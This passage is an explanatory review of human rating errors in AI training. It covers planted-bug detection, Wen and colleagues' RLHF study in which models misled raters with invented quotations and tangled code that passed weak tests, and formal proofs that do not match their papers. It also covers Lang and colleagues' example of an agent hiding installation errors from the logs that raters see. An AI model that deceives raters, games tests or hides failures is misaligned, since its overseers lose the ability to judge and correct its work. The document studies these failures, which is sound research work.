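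Length mainly lowers the chance of finding the flaw. A rater with time to read a quarter of the 2,000 lines will come across the wrong one about a quarter of the time. Extra steps also produce false alarms. If a rater wrongly doubts 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false doubt in a flawless chain of 30 steps is

$$1 - 0.98^{30} = 0.45$$

so the rater will often have an objection to the better output as well as to the worse one. A cheap conclusive check, such as running the averaging function on three numbers, gets around most of this.

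### Bugs planted in short programs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested reviewers on code with planted errors. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then explain each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. Contractors also had to confirm that an AI critic, a language model that lists the problems it finds in an answer, missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both researchers and critics.

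An edited program is close to a dominated option, since it is the original plus a fault. But the reviewers saw it without the original beside it, so the study measures the detection rate $d$ in the earlier accuracy formula, not how often people choose the worse of two programs.

The reviewers came from the same pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up in manuals, and they spent a median of around 50 minutes on each program. Even so, they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either ChatGPT with a suitable prompt or CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained for the job. McAleese and colleagues plot the catch rates but give no percentages in the text.

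The code wasn't long. Answers in the training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 95% had no more than 660. The study didn't vary length, but it shows that experienced people can miss a bug in a page of code after reviewing it for most of an hour.

McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews to find out why, and give three reasons, in order of importance:

- Reviewers working without AI help made fewer comments.
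- Many tasks needed knowledge that the reviewers lacked, for example of a particular Python library.
- Some of the bugs were just hard to spot.

The order is the researchers' judgment. They didn't give the same bug to reviewers with and without the relevant knowledge, so it is unknown how many misses better-informed reviewers would have avoided.

Models catch more bugs than people partly because they report problems more readily. In the training data, human critiques averaged 126 tokens and model critiques 310. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the planted bug, and the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. People made far fewer trivial or false complaints than the models. The models' higher catch rate therefore overstates their advantage in telling flawed code from sound code, as with the more suspicious rater in the signal detection example.

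The planted bugs were also harder to find than a second set of bugs, which ChatGPT had produced by itself and earlier raters had noticed. Human reviews of that second set were complete more often. Neither set gives the miss rate for ordinary AI code, because the contractors designed the planted bugs to be hard to find and the second set excludes every bug that the earlier raters missed.

Some reviewers started from the critic's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often deleted comments and less often added them. Their reviews were more complete than those of unaided reviewers. Compared with the critic's own reviews, they were no more complete but contained fewer false complaints. On the naturally occurring bugs, other contractors preferred the assisted reviews to unaided human reviews 60% of the time, and preferred the critic's reviews to unaided ones 63% of the time, so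 the assisted reviewers mostly contributed by removing false complaints.

CriticGPT also found problems in answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they said the problem substantially lowered their rating. When the second person had no critique, only 6% of "flawless" answers got a similarly poor rating. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the critic had selected the answers behind the 24%, and a critique can persuade a reviewer of a problem that isn't there. Still, if anything close to 24% of the flagged answers really were bad, 6% is a low rate for second raters to catch what the first ones missed. Both critics belong to the GPT-4 generation, so these figures are weak evidence of how much current models would catch.

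### Choosing between a working and a broken program

McAleese and colleagues also ran a test closer to an ordinary pairwise comparison. They had ChatGPT attempt hard problems, like those in programming contests, repeatedly until they had one solution to each that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to decide which solution was correct, without running either.

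Accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and on some pairs the contractors struggled to tell the two solutions apart. Critiques of both solutions didn't help significantly. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because it had one attempt to find the bug, while ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve the problems.

This is the most direct evidence here that accuracy falls with difficulty, since the problems differed in difficulty and the tests supplied the right answers. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps, because a harder contest problem usually needs a longer chain of reasoning and may also need a less familiar algorithm or more code. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to write equivalent solutions to one problem in 5, 10 and 20 steps, each with the same mistake. The passing program also may not strictly dominate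 the failing one, because the failing one can be clearer.

### Three minutes for a fifteen-minute text

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people much less time. In the reading task, 35 people saw a question about a text, two possible answers, and an AI's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the text. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem, and could run it on their own inputs.

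The reference answers came from checks that these raters didn't have time to do. For each reading question, three to five people had worked out the answer with no time limit. The programming problems had an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the raters' errors. Wen and colleagues started with 45 readers and 20 programmers, and after a training round dropped those who did very badly, cheated or simply agreed with the AI. They also paid raters more for correct judgments. The readers used their full three minutes, and the programmers used more than nine of their ten.

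Each task compared outputs from a model before and after RLHF. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. A false approval means a rater accepted a wrong output.

| Task | False approvals before RLHF | False approvals after RLHF | All errors before | All errors after |
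|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The paper's summary gives the increases in false approvals as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% in both cases.

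After the model was trained with RLHF, the readers accepted about two-thirds of its wrong answers, compared with the half they would have accepted by guessing. The researchers counted "unsure" responses as rejections, so every acceptance came from someone who leaned toward the wrong answer. This is the clearest sign so far that $g$, the chance of choosing correctly without finding the flaw, can fall below 50% with AI outputs. The total error rates are harder to interpret because being unsure about a correct output also counts as an error.

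Before RLHF, the model's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. After RLHF, the persuasive arguments were more consistent. They quoted passages from the text that didn't really support the model's answer, or included invented quotations and statistics. A rater could have exposed an invented quotation by searching the text for it, but had only three minutes to check the whole argument.

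Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the length of the texts. The people who supplied the reference answers had unlimited time and did much better, but they also worked in groups and didn't face an AI arguing for the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues varied the length of legal memos to test whether lawyers favour longer ones, not whether flaws are harder to find in them. None of these studies measured how quickly detection falls as an output gets longer and everything else stays the same.

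### Bugs in the training set-up

Wen and colleagues presented their results as evidence that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the study's code and attribute a significant portion of the findings to major bugs in the training set-up.

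In the reading task, the code cut each text to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the model, so the model usually couldn't identify the right answer. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the text, so it couldn't distinguish true arguments from false ones either. The model could therefore raise its reward only by making its arguments sound convincing.

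Chandna and colleagues then corrected the set-up for the general reward model. They gave the full text to both models, switched to newer ones that could handle it, and asked for the argument before the answer. The reward still rose during training, but so did the share of correct answers, to about 70%. In the original set-up, by contrast, the answers became more convincing but not more accurate.

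Real raters can't read a long article before judging an answer, which may justify the original set-up's use of a reward model that hasn't seen the text. But the set-up also hides most of the text from the model that has to answer the question. Raters' limits don't justify that, and a company training a real product would try to avoid it.

The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three experiments, didn't repeat any of the tests with people, and changed several things at once. With the newer models, removing the text again lowered accuracy but didn't bring back the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. The missing text therefore can't fully explain that pattern. In the programming task, the same kind of cut affected about 30% of the problem descriptions, which is a smaller fault.

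The measurements of human accuracy are still valid, because none of these bugs affected the raters. They saw the full text and a real AI output, and accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. Convincing wrong answers of this kind can exist, and people given three minutes are bad at catching them. But the results are no longer evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers, or that it would raise false approvals by anything like 24 points.

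### Wrong programs that pass the rater's tests

The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code, which should have made their task much easier. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated this by rewarding the language model whenever its program passed the two simplest official tests.

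This crude rule matched human judgment well. Its correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. The raters' verdicts correlated only 0.49 with actual correctness, so they were closer to the results of two simple tests than to those of the full set.

A model trained to pass simple tests then produced wrong programs that passed all three to five of the tests that raters wrote. Before RLHF, its wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one example, a program passed four of a rater's tests, and the rater was certain that it was correct, although it passed only 26.8% of the official tests. If the rater's tests had been as demanding as randomly chosen official ones, and independent of each other, the chance of passing all four would have been

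$$0.268^4 \approx 0.005$$

or about one in 200. Wen and colleagues picked this example as an illustration, so it isn't typical, but it shows why a few easy tests say so little. They all probe the cases that the program handles correctly.

The trained model's programs were also harder to follow. They used fewer helper functions, which split a program into named parts that each do one job, and had more branches and loops, which gave readers more possible paths to trace. Raters could often find the mistake in the clearer programs by reading, but with the tangled ones they gave up on the logic and relied on their tests. This suggests that additional steps make errors harder to find, but the researchers only observed this pattern. The same training also changed how well the programs did on simple tests, so we can't tell how many of the extra false approvals were due to the tangled code.

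When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing every official test, more of its programs were correct, and false approvals rose much less. Running the full tests took no more human effort than running the two simple ones, but someone had to write them first.

Tests can also reject correct programs, for instance by requiring one exact error message when another would do just as well. OpenAI found that some tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems used to test AI coding, rejected correct solutions.

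Tests can fail correct programs or pass wrong ones, and these two mistakes affect a pairwise comparison differently. In another invented example, a set of tests passes 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, and the results for the two programs in a pair are independent.

| Correct program | Wrong program | Share of pairs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | 76% | Right |
| Fails | Passes | 1% | Wrong |
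| Same result for both | Same result for both | 23% | None |

A rater who follows the tests, and guesses when they don't show which program is better, is right in 87.5% of pairs. Nearly all the errors come from the guesses. Weak tests mostly neither help nor mislead the rater, unless the wrong program passes and the rater never tries the other one. Tests that reject correct programs do more harm when combined with weak ones, because the rater then has what looks like proof that the better program is broken.

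### When few people can judge the work

There is even less experimental evidence about how raters' knowledge affects their accuracy. Wen and colleagues used only experienced readers and programmers, and say they didn't study how results differ with ability. In Yang and colleagues' study, the most senior lawyers chose the intended memo least often, but they may have had different standards. Recent AI work in mathematics gives some idea of what happens when even specialists lack some of the necessary knowledge, though nobody has measured their accuracy.

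In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems set by leading mathematicians for the First Proof challenge. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, the company thought at least five attempts were likely correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

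On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 of them in his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he thought seven were relevant and found only one with a formally verified proof. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results.

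Expertise doesn't help much if the writing is bad enough. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. Rejecting the paper for that reason would be reasonable, but it wouldn't show that the theorem is false. In a pairwise comparison, the same reaction could lead an expert to choose a readable wrong proof over an unreadable correct one.

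Later that month, OpenAI announced a result that was harder to check because of both its length and the knowledge required. It said a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI kept it private while five physicists decided what to do with it. They want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it, so other mathematicians can't check it yet.

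### What a formal proof settles

Mathematicians can avoid much of this work with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. The author states the theorem and writes out every step in Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. The program either accepts the proof or reports where the proof fails. Its accuracy doesn't drop when a proof is long or sounds confident.

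Formal proofs change what a human reader has to do. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 249-page document on 1 August 2026 containing ten results, each with a formal proof. Someone who trusts Lean and only wants to know whether the theorems are true can skip the arguments. They still have to check that each formal statement means what the paper claims, which requires knowing the field's definitions, but this takes much less time than checking the arguments.

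According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main October results had been written out in Lean, which checks proofs by computer. OpenAI warned that some of the rest might contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some have errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof.

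One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A wrong sign is easy to overlook in a long calculation, but Lean would reject a faithful formalization of the argument. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The 17 changed manuscripts make up 2.4% of the 722 released, but this isn't an error rate, because some revisions only fixed a citation or clarified an assumption, and few people can have read most of the manuscripts by then.

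Even where a Lean proof exists, it may not be a proof of what the reader has in front of them. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem is that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. This is true, because $p(x) = (x-1)^2(x+1)$, and neither factor can be negative in that range. But the researchers wrote a proof with a mistake in it, which claimed that $p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2$. You can see that this is wrong by setting $x$ to 0, which gives 1 in the original formula and −1 in the factored one. They asked ChatGPT to turn the faulty proof into Lean. It quietly used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result.

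Suppose a rater has to choose between the faulty written proof and a correct one that is otherwise identical, and therefore dominates it. Both can come with a Lean file that passes, so the check doesn't help the rater choose. Worse, the rater may take the passing file as a reason not to look at the algebra.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's most famous proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down, and published a paper along with Lean code. At one point the paper needs to limit the size of the solution to an equation, written $N^{-1}F$, using the size of its input $F$. The paper and the closest result in the code are:

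$$\text{Paper:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

$$\text{Lean:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

Here $\|F\|_{C^m}$ is the largest value that $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $m$ reaches, and $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants. The paper claims that four more derivatives of the input are enough, while the code uses five. The paper's claim is stronger because it still guarantees a small solution when $F$ and its derivatives up to order $m+4$ are small but the next one is enormous. The Lean version guarantees almost nothing in that case. Lean has therefore not verified the paper's claim. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

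None of this shows that the theorem is false, and Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen told reporters that he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.

A Lean proof is therefore very good evidence that the formal theorem is true, but it doesn't settle which of two written arguments is better. To judge that, someone still has to compare each argument with its code, line by line if necessary. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text into code, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This is a worst-case result, and many individual proofs will be easy to translate. But careful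 translation takes time and knowledge of both the mathematics and Lean, so the formal check saves less work than it was meant to.

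## What rating errors do to preference data and reward models

A rater who picks the dominated output adds one wrong record to the preference data. A few wrong records scattered at random do limited damage because the correct ones outnumber them. The damage is much greater when many raters make the same mistake for the same reason.

### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose output A dominates output B, and raters choose B in a fraction $e$ of a large number of comparisons. A reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula fits these data best when its scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ predict the observed rate:

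$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(s_A-s_B))} = 1-e \quad\text{so}\quad s_A-s_B=\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The reward gap between A and B is 2.94 with 5% errors and 0.71 with 33% errors, which is about the rate at which the lawyers departed from the intended order. The reward model still ranks A above B as long as fewer than half of the choices are wrong.

If every gap shrank in the same proportion, developers could compensate. RLHF usually includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ that keeps the system close to its starting point. In its ideal form, training multiplies the system's odds of producing A rather than B by $\exp((s_A-s_B)/\beta)$. When $\beta$ is 1, that factor is 19 for the larger gap and 2 for the smaller one. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.24 raises the factor for the smaller gap to 19.

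But the gaps won't shrink evenly, because some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose raters choose wrongly 5% of the time when the flaw is a rude tone and 40% of the time when it is a wrong drug dose. The fitted gaps are 2.94 and 0.41. If the penalties add, a rude tone lowers an answer's score about as much as seven wrong doses. The reward model still ranks both pairs correctly, but it scores a polite answer with the wrong dose above a rude answer with the right one. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help, because it scales both gaps by the same factor.

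### When the worse output wins

If raters choose B 60% of the time, the same formula gives a gap of −0.41, and the reward model learns that B is better. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the mistake. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the 60% figure is about 5 percentage points, which leaves some doubt about which output raters favour, but with 10,000 it falls to half a point.

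The earlier accuracy formula shows how strong a misleading cue has to be. Accuracy falls below 50% when

$$g < \frac{0.5 - dc}{1-d}$$

where $d$ is again the chance of finding the flaw, and $c$ and $g$ are the chances of choosing correctly with and without finding it. If $c$ is 95% and 40% of raters find the flaw, $g$ has to fall below 20%. If only 10% find it, anything below 45% is enough. A slightly more confident tone could therefore reverse the learned order for a well-hidden flaw, but hardly for an obvious one.

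One of the compact lotteries strictly dominates the other, but 68% of people chose the worse one. A model fitted to their choices would therefore score the worse lottery 0.75 higher than the better one.

Some training data contain similar reversals. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences between movements of a simulated robot hand with the reward formula for the task. People contradicted the formula 60% of the time in one data set and 55% in another. These contradictions aren't necessarily errors, because the pairs weren't designed to contain a dominated option and people may have valued something the formula ignores. But a reward model trained on these preferences will still tend to rank movements in the opposite order from the formula.

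*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent ratings in two RLHF data sets were skewed in particular directions rather than cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. These judgments had no reference answer, so it is unclear which verdicts were right, but random mistakes alone would rarely change so many majorities.

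*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that training can also magnify a reward model's mistakes. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives its highest scores to 1% of outputs. If someone generates 100 outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will be one of these mistakes 63% of the time, because $1-0.99^{100}\approx0.63$. RLHF has a similar effect because it trains the model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

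### Asking five raters

Developers can ask several raters about each pair and keep the majority verdict. If five raters are each right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2$$

| Accuracy of each rater | Accuracy of the majority | Score gap from single judgments | Score gap from majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
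| 95% | 99.9% | 2.94 | 6.76 |
| 67% | 80% | 0.71 | 1.36 |
| 45% | 41% | −0.20 | −0.38 |
| 33% | 20% | −0.71 | −1.36 |

Majority voting improves accuracy only when raters are right more than half the time. If each rater is right 45% of the time, increasing the panel from five raters to 101 reduces the majority's accuracy from 41% to about 16%.

The calculation assumes that one rater's mistake on a pair doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption fails when the same cue misleads several raters. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on six pairs out of ten, but only 32.5% of the time on the other four, where a confident tone misleads them. Their average accuracy is 67%, as in the second row of the table. A majority vote of five raters is right 99% of the time on the first group and 20% on the second, so overall accuracy is still 67%. A much larger panel would do worse, with accuracy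 falling toward 60%.

A developer who looks only at average accuracy can't tell this situation from the one in the table. Pooling worked well for the lawyers partly because their most visible cue, length, nearly always favoured the memo intended to be better.

### How many judgments a small margin needs

Even independent raters need many judgments to settle a close comparison. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measures closeness by the preference margin $\delta$, the share of judgments for one side minus one half. To distinguish that share from 50%, a study needs about

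$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

judgments. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution, $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false alarm, and $\beta$ here is the risk of missing a real preference. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the preference, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the formula becomes $n \approx 1.96/\delta^2$.

| Share choosing the better output | Margin | Judgments needed |
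|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.17 | 68 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 784 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,900 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. Raising the chance of detection to 90%, the standard Lee uses, changes 1.96 to 2.63 and increases the number of judgments by about a third.

A reward model can learn from 784 judgments of different pairs if the worse outputs all have the same kind of flaw and the model can detect what they have in common. The test also establishes only which output raters prefer. If 45% of them choose the better output, 784 judgments are enough to show convincingly that they favour the worse one.

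Lee applied the formula to comparisons between whole AI models. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, 34 pairs of models had at least 200 judgments each. Six of these pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and the median pair among the six would need about 500 judgments. On a similar site for code, where people could see the programs run, 41% of comparisons were that close. A small margin between models can occur even when people judge well, because each model may give the better answer about half the time.

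In Lee's paper, the median margin was 0.285 on MT-Bench, a fixed set of well-chosen prompts, and 0.321 on Chatbot Arena. These figures don't support Lee's suggestion that such a set produces larger margins.

Shared errors raise the required number further. If any two judgments have correlation $\rho$, getting as much information as $n_0$ independent judgments takes

$$n = \frac{n_0(1-\rho)}{1-n_0\rho}$$

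For a margin of 0.05 and a 90% chance of detection, $n_0$ is 1,051. A correlation of 0.0001 raises the required number of judgments to 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, $n_0\rho$ exceeds 1, so no number of judgments is enough.

Lee found practically no correlation on Chatbot Arena. However, Lee checked only judgments of the same prompt, and users rarely repeated prompts. This check would have missed a bias that affects every prompt, such as a preference for long answers.

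### Pairs that everyone gets right

The opposite problem occurs when nobody errs on a pair, because $e$ is then 0 and the formula gives an infinite score gap. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which studies reward models trained on graded preferences such as "slightly better", explains why. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, it can always improve the fit by scaling up its scores. A record with a rating error limits this, because the penalty for disagreeing with it grows with the scores.

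Bliemer, Rose and Chorus raised a version of this problem for choice surveys in *Dominancy in stated choice surveys and impact on scale* (2014). Their later article, *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences* (2017), measures it with 2,500 simulated people who chose between two routes. Each minute of travel lowered a route's value by 0.2, and each dollar lowered it by 1.2. The simulated people followed the logit choice model when there was a tradeoff but always took the better route when one dominated. The researchers then fitted an ordinary logit model to the choices.

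| Questions with a dominated route | Estimated value of a minute | Estimated value of a dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.196 | −1.187 |
| 25% | −0.247 | −1.461 |
| 68% | −0.374 | −2.140 |

When 68% of the questions are of this kind, the estimates are nearly double the true values. The estimates for time and money grow by similar amounts, so the implied price of an hour barely changes, from the true $10 to $10.49. The predicted choices change much more. For a choice between a 10-minute route for $3 and a 25-minute route for $2, the true values imply that 86% of people take the faster route, while the inflated estimates imply 97%.

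Bliemer and colleagues also surveyed 360 real people, who chose a dominated route 75 times in 5,760 choices. Only about 2,700 of those choices offered a dominated route, so the error rate among those was 2.8%. The survey used four sets of eight questions, and every question in one set had a dominated route. No values could be identified from simulated answers to that set, because the simulated people never made a mistake. The real answers included a few errors, which made it possible to identify the values.

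Many researchers discard respondents who fail a dominance test. When Bliemer and colleagues removed the 51 people who had chosen a dominated route at least once, the estimates rose by another 15%. They recommend keeping the dominance questions and using a model that allows for less noise when one option dominates.

A reward model trained on many pairs in which one output plainly fails may similarly become too confident about close pairs. The route studies didn't test this, and a large reward model can learn to treat obvious failures separately, unlike a model with only two coefficients.

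### Experiments that add wrong labels

Researchers usually test the effect of rating errors by deliberately adding errors to the data. The standard procedure, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses, is to pick a fixed share of pairs at random and swap the chosen and rejected outputs. None of the experiments below used pairs built to contain a dominated output, so some original labels will already have been wrong, and swapping those corrects them.

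*CompassDPO* (2026) swapped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a data set about safe answers, trained systems on each version, and tested them on unaltered data. Every method got worse as more labels were swapped. Standard direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model, was highly sensitive to the swaps. The score-gap formula predicts that wrong labels only shrink the gap between scores, but it assumes many judgments of each pair. With few judgments per pair, a large model can memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging them out.

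*Beyond Binary Preferences* found much less harm. The researchers took human labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", replaced some with random ones, and trained a reward model on the result. They then measured how well the model picked the better output on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. They report that replacing 25% of the labels did little damage and that the model still learned something useful at 50%.

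These percentages are higher than the share of labels that end up wrong, because a random replacement often still favours the right output. Of the seven levels, three favour one output, three favour the other and one is a tie. If the original labels were all correct and none were ties, replacing half of them at random would leave 71% on the right side, 21% on the wrong side and 7% tied. Swapping the preferred output in half of the labels would leave no information about which output is better.

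Moving every label by one level had almost no effect, with RewardBench scores between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. This suggests that raters who are slightly too harsh or too generous do little harm. But a one-level shift can only turn a slight preference into a tie or a stronger preference. It cannot reverse the preference, so the test did not measure the effect of cues that make raters choose the worse output.

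If swaps are random and their rate $\epsilon$ is known, developers can correct for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that does this by replacing the usual training loss $L$ with

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(\text{as labelled}) - \epsilon\,L(\text{labels swapped})}{1-2\epsilon}$$

If 95% of raters truly prefer A and 20% of labels are then swapped at random, A wins 77% of the recorded comparisons. Subtracting the error rate, $\epsilon=0.2$, and dividing by $1-2\epsilon=0.6$ recovers the 95%. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the labels contain no information, and the correction fails because the denominator is zero.

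The same correction makes the estimate worse when a cue misleads most raters. If the better output wins only 40% of comparisons, the correction lowers that figure to $(0.4-0.2)/0.6$, or 33%. *CleanRM* (2026) rejects the assumption of a single error rate because rates can differ substantially from pair to pair.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested methods on label swaps whose probability depended on features of the pair. Methods that applied the same correction to every pair did moderately well, and a method that estimated the swap probability separately for each pair did best. But that method had an advantage because the experimenters created the swaps from the kind of features it could learn. A developer working with real raters doesn't know which features mislead them.

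No one knows how many labels in real preference data are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives an error rate of 5–20% for most cases, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences. Without reference answers, such estimates can count differences in taste as errors.

*RLTHF* (2025) instead tested whether changing suspect labels improves the trained system. The researchers used a model to identify suspect human labels (25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a set of summaries) and reversed them. Systems trained with the reversed labels improved more than systems trained on the originals, which suggests the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced. The improvement could also be partly due to similar biases in the model that chose the labels and whatever judged the final outputs.

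### Wrong answer keys

The clearest measurements of how errors affect a trained model come from tasks with answer keys. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) made some or all of the answers in a key wrong, then trained a model on maths problems by rewarding answers that matched the key. The experiment shows what happens when training rewards the worse output, though it didn't use preference data.

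Training with 10% of the answer keys wrong lowered accuracy by 1.5%. Training with all of them wrong lowered it by 8.5–10.0% compared with training on correct keys, depending on the test. Earlier researchers had found a smaller loss and concluded that this kind of training tolerates bad data. Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong keys from that work and had to remove 16.4% of the examples, mostly because the "wrong" answers were valid alternatives or the same answer in another format.

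They also dispute an experiment in which a model kept improving although up to 40% of its rewards were flipped at random. With a 40% chance of a flipped reward, a correct attempt still receives 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4, so over many attempts training favours correct answers. A wrong answer key, by contrast, penalises the correct answer to that problem every time. In Zhu and Kang's main experiment, the wrong keys were also answers that the original model tended to give, so training reinforced its existing mistakes.

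Human errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang corrected 600 examples from a data set of questions that models must turn into database queries, and found mistakes in 62% of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. On the maths problems, none of the methods they tried for coping with noise did clearly better than the basic method.

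### Raters who see only part of the work

Some raters can't find the flaw however carefully they look, because they see only part of what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can keep the installation's error messages out of the log. If the log shows no output from the installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

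Suppose, using invented values, that skipping the installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and the same failure with the error hidden −6, because the user doesn't find out what went wrong. The hidden failure is strictly dominated by the visible one. But a rater who sees a silent log and thinks there is a 10% chance that it hides a failure will value that run at

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-6) = -0.6$$

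The dominated run looks 4.4 better than the visible failure, so the logit choice model predicts that the rater will pick the dominated run 99% of the time. Asking more raters doesn't help if they see the same log and have similar beliefs. By contrast, the readers in Wen and colleagues' study had the full text but not enough time to read it.

Lang and colleagues show that, even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF in this situation rewards how good the work looks to the rater, not how good it is. They prove what follows when the same run always produces the same log and the system that looks best isn't the one that is best. Compared with the best system, the trained one must show at least one of two faults:

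- Deceptive inflation: the rater overestimates its work by more on average, and the work looks better overall.
- Overjustification: the rater underestimates its work by less, but the work itself is worse.

A second example shows both faults. An agent has to install a package, and by default the log shows no output if the installation succeeds. When a simulated rater was 90% sure that no output meant success, the agent learned in training to skip the installation. When the rater was only 10% sure, the agent learned to install the package but fill the log with details that the rater would rather not read.

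Lang and colleagues then gave the reward model the simulated rater's exact beliefs, so that it could account for what the rater couldn't see. Ordinary RLHF had failed in all four settings they tested. The corrected version found the best behaviour in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppresses error messages, so the reward model can infer only an average value for the two cases, however much feedback it receives.

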